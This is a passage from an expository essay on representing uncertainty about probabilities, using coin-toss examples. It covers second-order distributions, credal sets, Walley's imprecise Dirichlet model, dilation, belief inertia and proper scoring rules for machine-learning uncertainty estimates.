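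Retraining on fresh data is an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty, though. Before the first toss, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior always predicts 1/2, so its predictions don't vary across repetitions, even though it has no information about the coin's bias. The variance across repetitions measures how much an estimate depends on the sample drawn, while the posterior variance measures how much uncertainty remains after one particular sample. For the tested coin, if it is fair, both variances are about 0.0024. For the untested coin, the variance across repetitions is 0 and the posterior variance is 0.083.

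### Conflict or ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues argue that the entropy measures would be questionable even with an exact posterior. They list properties that measures of uncertainty should have and find several violations:

- Epistemic uncertainty should be highest for a uniform belief, which they take to represent complete ignorance. Mutual information is 0.279 bits for the untested coin but 1 bit for a coin with two heads or two tails.
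- Epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when a belief moves along the scale without changing shape. But a belief spread evenly over biases from 0.3 to 0.7 has a mutual information of 0.039 bits, and one spread evenly from 0.6 to 1 has 0.068.
- Total uncertainty should rise when a belief spreads out around the same mean, but the entropy of the averaged prediction doesn't change.

They are also mistaken that mutual information can violate the spreading condition. Entropy is concave, so spreading a belief around a fixed mean can only lower the expected entropy. The total entropy stays the same, so mutual information cannot fall. Their example moves the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so it doesn't test the condition.

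Two requirements on the list also conflict. Pushing a uniform belief out to the two ends of the scale, without moving its mean, gives the belief that the coin has either two heads or two tails. The strict spreading condition requires this belief to be more uncertain than the uniform one, but another requirement is that no belief be more uncertain than the uniform one, so no measure can satisfy both. If spreading only has to avoid lowering the uncertainty, the two beliefs must be equally uncertain.

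The more serious complaint is that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance. A coin known to have either two heads or two tails gets the top score. That score is appropriate for deciding what to observe next, because one toss will show which kind of coin it is, but it is misleading as a measure of how little someone knows about the coin.

Wimmer and colleagues also doubt the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The 0.721 bits for the untested coin is an average over the agent's beliefs, while the coin's actual entropy could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues think total and epistemic uncertainty should both start at their shared maximum. Subtracting one from the other would then leave zero aleatoric uncertainty before the first toss, even for a fair coin. They suggest that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric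 uncertainty.

Their experiments show the same instability in trained networks. More training examples should not change how much chance a task involves, but in three of four comparisons the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. In another test, networks trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones had to classify random polygons. A Laplace approximation assigned almost all the extra uncertainty to the epistemic part, while an ensemble divided it between the two parts. How a learner approximates its posterior can therefore affect the split as much as the evidence does.

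One alternative measure is the variance of the candidate probabilities, which stays the same when a belief moves along the scale. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) adopts variance partly because it also applies to learners that don't describe their hypotheses by parameters. *Position* lists two other families, one based on distance from a reference set of beliefs and the other on proper scoring rules, which are losses that are lowest on average when a forecaster reports its true probabilities. But any measure that cannot fall when a belief spreads around its mean, whatever its formula, must assign at least as much uncertainty to the coin with two heads or two tails as to the untested coin, even though the learner has ruled out every other possibility for the first coin.

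### Averaging back to one number

Others object to second-order probabilities altogether. Savage considered them in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) because people feel surer of some probabilities than of others. In his example, someone judges all 32 possible sequences of five tosses equally likely, but also thinks that four or five heads are more probable than heads on the first two tosses. The first judgement implies probabilities of 6/32 and 8/32 respectively, which contradicts the second, so the person must give one up. Most people would give up the one they are less sure of, and Savage regretted that his theory could not express this difference in confidence.

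He nevertheless thought that second-order probabilities faced "insurmountable difficulties". The first, which he credited to Max Woodbury, is that an agent with a distribution over an event's probability can take the mean of that distribution. The mean then serves as the single probability that the second level was meant to improve on, so the second level adds nothing.

The objection is correct for an isolated bet if the agent maximises expected utility. The smooth ambiguity model avoids it only by dropping expected utility maximisation. But the mean is not enough when an agent can learn before it acts, for example by buying advice about a coin's bias. The agent still averages over biases at every step, but it needs the whole posterior to work out how the advice could change that average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good that, roughly,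 new information has positive expected value for an agent with precise probabilities. The agent can use the posterior to calculate that value and decide whether the information is worth its price.

Some critics accept this but still see no need for a second kind of probability. In 1987 the philosopher Henry Kyburg argued in *Higher Order Probabilities* that an ordinary joint distribution can serve the same purpose. Judea Pearl went further, arguing in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* that information about a probability's accuracy is already part of the model that supplies the probability. In the coin example, a joint distribution over the bias and the tosses already includes the distribution over biases. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) builds on this view by treating higher-order probabilities as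 quantities derivable from the original model. The dispute is mostly about how to represent the information, since both sides keep the distribution over biases, which a bare report of 1/2 omits.

### Whether a second level needs a third

Savage's other difficulty was that a second level of probability leads to a third. An agent that is unsure about a coin's bias can also be unsure which distribution over biases is right, and so on in an "endless hierarchy". He found such a hierarchy hard to interpret, and noted that averaging over all its levels would still produce a single number.

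*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems*, a paper from the 1980s, presents this as a dilemma. The hierarchy must end either in exact probabilities or in possibilities without probabilities. If it ends in exact probabilities, it is unclear why an agent that doubts its distributions should be certain of the weights it gives them. A small error in those weights can change a decision, just as a small error in an ordinary probability can.

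A third level often makes no difference in practice. Suppose an agent cannot decide between a uniform prior over a coin's bias and a prior split equally between two heads and two tails, and gives each prior a probability of 1/2. It can merge them into one prior, with half its weight spread evenly over all biases, a quarter at 0 and a quarter at 1. The merged prior gives the same predictions as the original mixture for every sequence of tosses of that coin.

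The third level matters when there is more than one coin. Imagine a mint that makes either only fair coins or only coins with two identical sides, half of them double-headed and half double-tailed. The agent thinks each kind of mint equally likely, so it gives two tosses of any one coin a 3/4 probability of matching. If the first coin's two tosses match, the probability that the mint makes only double-sided coins rises to 2/3, and the probability that two tosses of a different coin from the same mint will match rises to 5/6. An agent with a separate belief about each coin would learn nothing about the second coin from the first. Tosses, coins and mints each justify a level because the agent can observe and predict something at each one. Further levels would stop affecting predictions once they added nothing to observe or predict, but this does not justify the 1/2 that the agent gave each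 kind of mint.

The regress is also a potential problem for the main alternative to second-order distributions, which is to use a range or set of probabilities. Williamson (2014), in *How Uncertain Do We Need to Be?*, argues that however a forecaster expresses uncertainty about a forecast, there will be good reasons to express a further level, either as imprecision or as higher-order probability. Someone who replaces 1/2 with the range from 0.49 to 0.51 can be asked why the range has exactly those endpoints. Rinard, in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, raises a similar objection to sets of probability functions, comparing it to the problem of saying exactly where the borderline cases of a vague word like "tall" begin.

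Williamson would stop the regress by tying uncertainty to the statements that the agent's language can express, and he defends a single precise probability function over them. If the language can express statements about a coin's bias, that function already includes a distribution over biases, so his view allows second-order distributions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a model of belief needs only as many levels as its purpose requires, just as a model of the tides needs the moon but can leave out Venus. I find this practical answer convincing for the coins, where one can calculate whether another level would change a decision, but it gives less guidance when nobody can do that calculation.

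### Certainty inside the wrong model

A posterior distributes belief only among the hypotheses the agent started with. Savage points out that if the prior gives a set of biases zero probability, no amount of evidence can change that. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 20 or 60 per cent of the time, with equal probability, but the coin is fair. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds in favour of 60 per cent are 1.5⁵⁰ to 1, or about 640 million to one. The agent's mutual information is practically zero, yet its prediction is still wrong by ten percentage points.

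Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish *model uncertainty*, which is doubt about the choice of hypothesis space, from *approximation uncertainty*, which is doubt about which hypothesis in that space is best. The agent in the example has removed its approximation uncertainty without reducing its model uncertainty. Using a neural network flexible enough to represent almost any relationship does not solve this problem. Jiménez and colleagues point out that such networks still make systematic errors, because they learn from limited data and their training includes *regularisation*, techniques that favour simpler patterns.

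They demonstrate this with a curve that rises and falls rapidly on the left, where the data contain almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are noisy. Each network in their ensemble predicted both the height of the curve and the amount of noise around it. On the left, the networks all missed the curve in much the same way, so they disagreed little, and their noise estimates included their own errors. For example, if the true noise has a variance of 0.01 and the predicted curve is off by 0.5, the average squared error is 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26, and a network trained to match its noise estimate to its errors will predict a noise variance of about 0.26. On the left, where it had the most to learn, the ensemble therefore overestimated aleatoric uncertainty and underestimated epistemic uncertainty.

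A Bayesian can reply that the agent should start with a wider range of hypotheses. This can work well. Suppose an agent has a uniform prior over biases but gives a probability of one in a million to a coin that alternates perfectly between heads and tails. After 20 alternating tosses, the odds are about two to one that the coin alternates, and after 30 they are about 2,400 to one. An agent that gave that possibility zero probability would miss the pattern while its measured epistemic uncertainty kept shrinking. The reply therefore works only if someone thought of the right hypothesis, or one close to it, before the data arrived.

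Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty a learner could reduce, and checking separately for systematic error on cases held back from training. This check would expose the networks' mistakes on the left of the curve, but not mistakes on kinds of cases that appear in neither the training data nor the cases held back.

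## What a set of distributions adds

A Bayesian agent needs a prior before it can learn anything. After a hundred tosses of a coin, most ordinary priors give nearly the same prediction, but before the first toss the prediction depends entirely on the prior. A Levi agent starts with many priors instead of choosing one, and keeps the whole range of predictions they give.

### Why a uniform prior is not ignorance

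The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Chandler (2014) that a uniform prior cannot represent knowing nothing about a quantity, even though it seems to treat all possible values alike. If you know nothing about X, you also know nothing about 1/X, but a distribution that is uniform over X is not uniform over 1/X.

The encyclopedia gives an example from climate science, where the time ice spends in a cloud is inversely related to the rate at which it falls. Suppose the ice stays in the cloud for between 1 and 4 hours, so it falls at between 1/4 and 1 cloud depths per hour. The probability that the ice leaves within two hours is 1/3 under a uniform prior over the time, but 2/3 under a uniform prior over the rate.

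Lists of outcomes cause the same problem, as Peirce's colour chart showed. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder imagines an urn of marbles of unknown colours. The probability of drawing a black marble is 1/2 if the possibilities are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour terms of English.

A uniform prior also commits the agent to very exact opinions. With the untested coin, it makes every number of heads from 0 to 100 equally likely in a hundred tosses, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101. This is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die, so the agent should prefer a bet on fewer than 17 heads to a bet on rolling a one. In a 2010 paper, James Joyce asked whether anyone's evidence about such a coin could justify that preference.

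The statistician Peter Walley formalised these complaints in a proof, which Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) summarise in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*. The proof uses an event's *lower* and *upper probability*, the smallest and largest probabilities that any distribution in the set gives it. Walley required two things of an ignorant agent. It must treat all outcomes alike (symmetry), and its opinion of an event must not depend on how finely anyone divides the other possibilities (embedding).

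If a bag may contain marbles of k colours, symmetry gives every colour the same lower probability. These cannot add up to more than 1, so each is at most 1/k. Embedding requires red's lower probability to stay the same however large k is, so it must be 0. The same reasoning applies to "not red" when the only categories are "red" and "not red", so its lower probability is also 0, which makes the upper probability of red 1. Only the range from 0 to 1, which Walley called *vacuous*, satisfies both symmetry and embedding, and no single distribution can produce it.

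A Bayesian can reject the embedding requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Williamson holds that the choice of a language already encodes some of our evidence, so someone who sorts marbles into eleven colours has different evidence from someone who sorts them into two. This is plausible for a chemist's categories but much less so for a list of colours made up on the spot.

### Levi's and Walley's case for sets

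Levi wrote in 1974 that in many situations "rational men ought not to have precise utility functions and precise probability judgments". He thought that even a person with perfect introspection could lack an exact probability, because the conflict between different opinions remained unresolved.

Levi compared such a person to a committee. Suppose one member gives two events a probability of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both members consider the events independent. The first member gives the two events together a probability of 1/9 and the second gives them 4/9, so the average is 5/18. But the average probability of each event is 1/2, so independence would require 1/4. Averaging has destroyed the one thing the members agreed on, while a set containing both opinions preserves it. (Levi also thought that such sets should be convex, which means that they contain every average of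 their members. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this conflicts with the argument about independence.)

Walley held that beliefs about a question should be indeterminate when there is little evidence about it. He interpreted the lower probability of an event as the highest price an agent would pay for a bet that wins 1 if the event happens, and the upper probability as the lowest price at which it would sell that bet. A Bayesian agent has one price for both, so at any other price it is willing either to buy or to sell. An agent with a vacuous opinion can decline to do either at every price between 0 and 1, which is a natural way to suspend judgement.

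Declining in this way differs from indifference. If you are indifferent between two bets, adding a penny to the prize of one makes you prefer it. But if you are undecided between a bet on the untested coin and a bet on a fair one, you may remain undecided after the penny is added.

Exact information can also lead to a range. Suppose a doctor knows that 60 per cent of patients have one symptom and 70 per cent have another, but not how often the symptoms occur together. The share with both could be anything from 30 to 60 per cent. To report any single figure, including the 42 per cent that follows from assuming independence, the doctor would have to assume something about how the symptoms are related without evidence for it.

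### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

A Levi agent updates each of its priors separately by conditioning, works out the prediction each one gives, and reports the lowest and highest. The family of priors worth two imaginary tosses, which produced the Levi agent's ranges for the two coins, belongs to Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* of 1996. In this model each prior is worth s imaginary observations, and the priors divide them among the possible outcomes in every possible proportion. After a heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss ranges

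from a/(n + s) to (a + s)/(n + s).

With s = 2, the range is [0, 1] for the untested coin and about [0.490, 0.510] for the tested one, as before. One head changes the untested coin's range to [1/3, 1], because a head is evidence against very low probabilities of heads but not against very high ones.

The width of the range is s/(n + s), so s is the number of observations it takes to halve the initial width. Bernard (2006) explains in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* why statisticians usually set s to 1 or 2. If s is close to 0, the agent is almost certain of heads after seeing a single head, and if s has no upper limit, the agent never learns anything.

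Bernard's example of a process with eight successes and two failures supports s = 1. The hypothesis is that the long-run success rate is at most 1/2. Different frequentist tests and supposedly neutral priors give figures for this hypothesis from 11/1,024 to 56/1,024 (about 0.011 to 0.055). Some of these fall below the customary threshold of 0.05 and others above it, so the conclusion depends on the method. With s = 1, the model's range for the probability of the hypothesis has exactly these endpoints, so it reflects the disagreement between methods.

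The model also meets the embedding requirement. Suppose six draws from a bag of marbles produce one red. With s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red ranges from 1/8 to 3/8, regardless of how many colours there are. A uniform prior gives 1/4 if the categories are "red" and "not red", but about 0.12 if there are eleven colours. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) notes that a uniform choice of prior depends on how one groups the outcomes.

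*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that s = 2 makes the agent learn too fast about outcomes that have not yet occurred. After ten tosses without a head, for example, the upper probability of heads is 1/6. But a coin with a 1/5 chance of heads, which is above that limit, would still give ten tails in a row about 11 per cent of the time. An upper limit that falls this quickly could be dangerous for an engineer estimating the risk of a failure that nobody has seen.

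The paper also considers sets in which the number of imaginary observations varies. Suppose each prior is equivalent to between 2 and 20 imaginary tosses, of which 40 to 60 per cent are heads. After five heads and five tails, the probability of heads ranges from 0.43 to 0.57. After ten heads, it ranges from 0.60 to 0.93. The second range is much wider, even though the number of tosses is the same, because the data conflict with all the priors.

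The range for the tested coin, [0.490, 0.510], is much narrower than the 95 per cent interval for the coin's bias, about [0.40, 0.60]. Each endpoint of the first range is an average over biases, so the width of that range measures only how much the prediction depends on the choice of prior. A Levi agent that reported only this range would understate how far the coin's bias could be from 1/2.

### Building a set from the data

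Machine-learning researchers now often construct credal sets without priors. The agent keeps every hypothesis whose *relative likelihood* is at least α, as with the set built from a single network's embeddings. A hypothesis's relative likelihood is the probability it gives the data, divided by the highest probability any hypothesis gives the data. If α = 0.15 and a coin lands heads on its only flip, the set contains every probability of heads from 0.15 to 1.

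*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the threshold α with a fair coin that lands heads six times in ten tosses. The best-fitting bias is 0.6, and the true bias, 0.5, makes the data about 0.82 times as probable as 0.6 does. With α = 0.9, the set runs from about 0.53 to 0.67 and excludes the true bias, while α = 0.8 would include it. The agent no longer needs a prior, but someone still has to choose α. Lowering it makes the set more likely to contain the true distribution but less informative.

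Nobody can list every neural network that passes the threshold, so the method trains a sample of them. It first trains one network to fit the data as well as possible, then trains several others and stops each one early, when its relative likelihood reaches an assigned value between α and 1. In an ordinary ensemble, every network trains to the end, so the predictions tend to cluster around those of the best-fitting network.

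Löhr and colleagues also change how the networks are initialised. Untrained networks usually give all labels similar probabilities, so a set built from their predictions is small and wrongly suggests low epistemic uncertainty. Löhr and colleagues instead initialise each network to give nearly all the probability to one label, and vary that label across networks. The initial set therefore covers almost every possible prediction and shrinks during training.

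### Measuring the uncertainty in a set

When all an agent knows is that one of N outcomes will occur, the Hartley measure of its uncertainty is log₂ N. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe a *generalized Hartley measure* for credal sets:

GH(Q) = Σ m(A) log₂ |A|.

The sum runs over all groups A of outcomes, |A| is the number of outcomes in the group, and the weights m(A) come from the lower probabilities. For a coin, {heads} gets the lower probability of heads, {tails} gets the lower probability of tails, and {heads, tails} gets the rest of the total weight of 1. After one head, these weights are 1/3, 0 and 2/3. The single outcomes add nothing to the sum because log₂ 1 = 0, and the pair adds its full weight because log₂ 2 = 1. So for two outcomes, the measure equals the width of the range.

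Shaker and Hüllermeier also discuss another measure, the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. In *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) instead propose half the greatest distance between any two distributions in the set. In their main version, the distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The table applies all three measures to the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2.

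| Tosses so far | Range for heads | Generalized Hartley | Upper minus lower entropy | Half the greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 head | 0.333 to 1 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 50 heads, 50 tails | 0.490 to 0.510 | 0.020 | 0.0003 | 0.010 |
| 100 heads | 0.980 to 1 | 0.020 | 0.139 | 0.010 |

The entropy difference behaves oddly. It does not change after the first head, because the range still includes both a fair coin and a two-headed one. It is also about 500 times as large for the coin that always landed heads as for the tested coin, although both ranges are equally wide. González-García and colleagues object that the difference has no clear meaning of its own, because it is only what remains after subtracting one quantity from another. The generalized Hartley measure is impractical when there are many outcomes, because it sums over every group of them,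 and 100 possible labels form about 10³⁰ groups. For a set built from an ensemble, the distance measure requires comparing only pairs of networks.

González-García and colleagues also describe aleatoric uncertainty by a range instead of one number. For each distribution in the set, they take the probability that the best guess is wrong. It ranges from 0 to 0.5 for the untested coin and from 0.49 to 0.5 for the tested one. This avoids Wimmer and colleagues' objection to averaging over the agent's beliefs. But because the distance measure depends on the most extreme members of the set, one badly trained network can make the measured epistemic uncertainty of the whole ensemble high.

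None of these measures can distinguish the untested coin from a coin known to have either two heads or two tails, when the agent has no view on which is more likely. The range is [0, 1] in both cases. Seeing one head would settle the second coin's bias, but would only raise the lower limit for the first to 1/3. A Levi agent that reports only the range for one toss therefore loses information, as a Bayesian agent does when it reports only the mean. The Levi agent must keep the full set of priors to predict how its opinion will change.

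### Choosing an action from a set

When the distributions in a set disagree about which action is best, the agent needs a further rule. Three common ones are:

- *Worst case*, as Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed for the tennis bets: choose the action whose lowest expected value across the set is highest.
- *E-admissibility*, which Levi favoured: choose any action that is best according to at least one distribution in the set.
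- *Maximality:* choose any action unless some single alternative is better according to every distribution in the set.

Suppose an agent can bet on heads to win 1, bet on tails to win 1, or take a guaranteed 0.40. The rules lead to different choices for the untested coin.

| Rule | Permitted with the untested coin | Permitted with the tested coin |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The certain 0.40 | Either bet |
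| E-admissibility | Either bet | Either bet |
| Maximality | Either bet or the certain 0.40 | Either bet |

E-admissibility excludes the certain 0.40 because, whatever the coin's bias, one of the bets is worth at least 0.50. Maximality allows it because neither bet is better than 0.40 for every bias. If the agent may also use Raiffa's method of tossing a fair coin to choose its bet, none of the rules permits taking the 0.40.

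The worst-case rule always gives each action a definite value, and it reproduces the choices people commonly make with Ellsberg's urn, but it ignores everything except the least favourable distribution. The other two rules often permit several actions. Williamson regards this as a kind of paralysis, while the Stanford Encyclopedia replies that sets are used partly to represent options that one cannot compare.

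### When learning widens the range

The philosopher Roger White described a puzzling case in 2010. You know nothing about whether a statement X is true. Somebody who does know takes a fair coin and paints over it so that you can't tell which side is heads. They write whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. They toss the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

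Before the toss, the probability of heads was exactly 1/2. The label "X" faces up with probability 1/2 whether or not X is true. For it to face up on a toss that lands heads, X must be true, so the probability of both together is p(X)/2. Dividing gives

p(heads, given that "X" faces up) = (p(X)/2)/(1/2) = p(X).

If your probability for X ranges from 0 to 1, so does your new probability for heads. If "not X" had landed face up, your new probability for heads would have been 1 − p(X), which has the same range. So whichever side you see, your probability for heads on a fair coin goes from 1/2 to [0, 1]. Philosophers call this *dilation*. White objected that if you already know what your opinion will be after the toss, you should hold it now.

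Defenders of sets reply that the label is evidence. If "X" faces up, someone certain of X would know that the coin had landed heads, and someone certain that X is false would know that it had landed tails. Only a person whose probability for X is exactly 1/2 can ignore the label. The sets that result from seeing "X" and from seeing "not X" also differ, even though their ranges are the same, because a prior that gives X a high probability moves towards heads in the first case and towards tails in the second.

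This explains the widening but doesn't remove its practical drawback. Suppose you follow the worst-case rule and can take either a certain 0.40 or a bet that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Before you look at the label, the bet is worth 0.50, so you prefer it. After you look, its lowest expected value is 0 whichever label you see, so you take the 0.40. If you foresaw this, you would pay up to 0.10 to avoid looking. Good's result about the value of new information rules out such a preference for a Bayesian agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bradley and Steele suggest that part of Good's result still holds for sets of distributions.

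Dilation also shows that interval width does not generally measure weight of evidence, because seeing the label adds evidence but widens the range. Joyce gives another case, which Vallinder discusses. An urn contains coins of unknown bias, and for every coin with bias α there is another with bias 1 − α. Every prior that fits this description gives a coin drawn from the urn a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads, so the range has no width even though nobody has tossed the coin. If the coin then lands heads, the probability of a second head is 1/2 plus twice the variance of the bias. That variance could be anything from 0 to 1/4, so the range widens to [1/2, 1] after one toss.

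Conflicting evidence can have a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom says that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. Together they provide more evidence than either would alone, but the range of probabilities is no narrower. Walley tentatively suggested using the width of the range to measure the weight of evidence, and Peden defends a measure that is also based on width. This works in the imprecise Dirichlet model because the width depends only on s and the number of observations.

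### A set too wide to learn from

If a set contains every possible prior, conditioning never narrows its predictions. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and the evidence has probability p₁ under the first and p₂ under the second. A prior that gives the first hypothesis probability x gives it, after the evidence,

p₁x / (p₁x + p₂(1 − x)).

This equals 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1, and takes every value in between as x varies. So if the probability of the first hypothesis ranged over [0, 1] before the evidence, it still does afterwards. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. For example, if an agent's set contains every prior over a coin's bias, its probability of heads on the next toss still ranges from 0 to 1 after 500 heads and 500 tails.

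Joyce accepted this result, writing that "you cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". He reasoned that someone who knows nothing about the coin also doesn't know how tosses should change their opinion. He mentioned that people who disagree might avoid the result by excluding priors whose first prediction is too close to 0 or 1 and priors that rule out any interval of biases.

Vallinder proves that this solution fails, because the remaining priors can still respond arbitrarily slowly to evidence. For example, suppose every prior must give the first toss a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. One such prior is equivalent to having already seen a million tosses, 89 per cent of them heads. After 500 actual heads and 500 tails, it still gives heads a probability of about 0.89. Vallinder shows that, in the same way, every value in the initial range remains possible after any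 finite number of tosses.

The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids this because none of its priors carries more weight than s observations. But that limit is itself a belief about the coin. With s = 2, the model places no limits on the probability that the next toss lands heads, but it gives a probability of at least 2/3 that two tosses will match. This effectively assumes that the coin is probably biased, in an unspecified direction. Walley called this state *near-ignorance*, and the model can learn from tosses only because its initial ignorance is not complete.

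Even near-ignorance can prevent learning if the agent might misread its observations. Piatti and colleagues prove that the imprecise Dirichlet model then keeps the range [0, 1] forever, however rare the errors are. Suppose a camera mistakes heads for tails, or tails for heads, once in a million tosses. The set includes priors arbitrarily close to certainty that the coin always lands tails. Seeing one head directly would refute that hypothesis, but even a thousand heads reported by the camera could all be errors, and some prior in the set is extreme enough to make this the more probable explanation.

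Such a small error rate would hardly affect a single uniform prior. Piatti and colleagues use medical tests as an example and argue that observation is normally imperfect in practice. Their result seriously weakens the claim that a learner can start with almost no knowledge and learn the rest from data. The remedy is to exclude the most extreme priors, but then the learner no longer starts out nearly ignorant about the next outcome.

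Vallinder thinks the problem extends to nearly all beliefs. If only evidence may exclude a prior, an agent without evidence must start with the range from 0 to 1, or just short of those ends, for every statement that could be true or false. To learn, it must exclude some priors for reasons other than evidence. That is sensible, but Bayesians do the same when they choose one prior, so the Levi agent has a much weaker claim to respect the evidence better than they do.

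Another response is to change how the agent learns. Methods based on relative likelihood discard hypotheses that fit the data badly, so stubborn ones do not stay in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a similar proposal to remove priors that gave the observed evidence an extremely small probability, but notes that nobody has worked out the details.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga argued that sets lead to bad decisions. In a version of the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, somebody offers you two bets on the untested coin, one after the other. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Both bets are on the same toss, so anyone who accepts both is certain to gain 5.

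If your probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet ranges from −10 to 15, so refusing either one seems permissible. But if you refuse both, you give up the sure gain from taking both. A Bayesian agent never refuses both, because bet A has a positive expected value whenever the probability of heads is below 0.6 and bet B does whenever it is above 0.4, so at least one bet is always worth taking.

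E-admissibility has this problem if you apply it to one bet at a time. It permits refusing A, which is best if heads is very likely, and refusing B, which is best if tails is very likely, but no single distribution recommends refusing both. The worst-case rule does better if you look ahead. If you accept A, you will also accept B, because together they guarantee 5. If you refuse A, you will refuse B too and gain nothing, so accepting A is better.

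Elga originally claimed that no reasonable decision rule for sets could forbid refusing both bets. Chandler, and independently Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that one kind of rule does forbid it, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele reply that this kind of rule gives unattractive results in other problems, but they think a rule may reasonably permit refusing both. Elga's bets therefore do not refute the use of sets, though they show that an agent who uses a set must plan a series of choices together.

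### Whether murky evidence requires a set

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, accepts that evidence can be too unclear to support any particular probability but denies that this requires a range of probabilities. Carr uses an example of Elga's in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems justified, but the exact endpoints of a range are no easier to justify, as in the regress objection to higher levels of probability.

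Carr works through the possible replies. If defenders of sets allow several different ranges, they have no reason to forbid a range containing only one number. If they require the range from 0 to 1 whenever the chances are unknown, almost every opinion becomes vacuous. The most promising reply is that the endpoints are vague, so probabilities near the middle count for more than those near the edges. But this gives the probabilities weights, which makes the set a second-order distribution.

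Carr therefore proposes that an agent keep a precise probability and also be uncertain which probability the evidence supports. The agent can assign a probability of 1/2 to heads on the untested coin without believing that the coin is fair. It can also hold that the coin could have any bias and that a few tosses would change its opinion. A plain range contains less information, because it only separates the biases the agent has ruled out from those it has not.

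Defenders of sets can answer that if the evidence supports no exact probability, having one goes beyond the evidence. Carr replies with an example in which you promise to pay a friend £100 if they wear neon yellow trousers to a lecture, and they arrive in trousers that are a borderline case of neon yellow. It may be unclear whether you owe the money, but you have no duty to pay in some unclear way. Similarly, an agent need not adopt an imprecise probability just because it is unclear which precise one they should have.

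Carr's argument is strong against the claim that rationality requires sets, but weaker as a guide to what an agent should believe, because Carr deliberately doesn't say which precise probability fits murky evidence. Anyone who programs a learner has to choose a prior, and trying several is a practical way to see how much the choice affects the prediction. The argument also doesn't defend a learner that reports only 1/2, because Carr's agent needs further beliefs about the coin's bias, and about what its evidence supports, to express what defenders of sets express with a range.

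## Whether honest doubt can be rewarded

A learner may hold a second-order distribution or a credal set and still not report it. A neural network learns to give whatever answers reduce its loss, and a forecaster paid by results has a similar incentive. Under some losses, a learner does best by reporting its ordinary probabilities honestly, but it is much harder to find a loss under which it does best by honestly reporting its doubt about those probabilities.

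### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster believes that a coin will land heads with probability p but reports q. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and let the loss be the squared difference between q and the result. The forecaster then expects a loss of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. A loss is a *proper scoring rule* if no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. It is *strictly* proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Squared loss, often called the Brier score, and cross-entropy are both strictly proper.

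Some natural-looking losses fail this test. If the loss is the absolute difference between q and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails), a forecaster who believes heads has probability 0.6 expects to lose 0.6 − 0.2q. The forecaster minimizes this expected loss by reporting q = 1, as if heads were certain.

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects its best score when it reports what it believes, even if the belief is false. In training, the observed frequencies take the place of the belief, so a classifier's output can approximate the true proportion.

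### A loss that punishes doubt

*Evidential deep learning* trains one network to output a second-order distribution directly, which avoids the extra computation of an ensemble or an approximate posterior. For a yes-or-no question, the network outputs two positive numbers that work like counts of heads and tails. The pair (1, 1) represents a uniform belief about the bias, and (51, 51) represents the belief about the tested coin. The training data are still ordinary labels, one per case.

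Many of these methods score a second-order report Q by applying an ordinary loss to each possible bias θ and averaging the results, weighted by Q. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) show that this gives the learner a reason to hide its doubt. With the squared loss and a result y,

average of (θ − y)² = (m − y)² + variance of Q,

where m is the mean of Q. A uniform belief therefore adds 1/12 to the loss on every toss, however the coin lands. The learner can always avoid this cost by reporting m with complete certainty, and the best m is the observed share of heads. After one head and one tail, the best report is certainty that the bias is 1/2, exactly as it is after 50 of each.

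The same happens with every convex loss, including cross-entropy. A loss is convex if the loss for the average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. With a concave loss, where the reverse holds, the learner may claim certainty about something the data have ruled out. The plain distance is both convex and concave, and after six heads and four tails it is lowest for a learner certain that the coin always lands heads.

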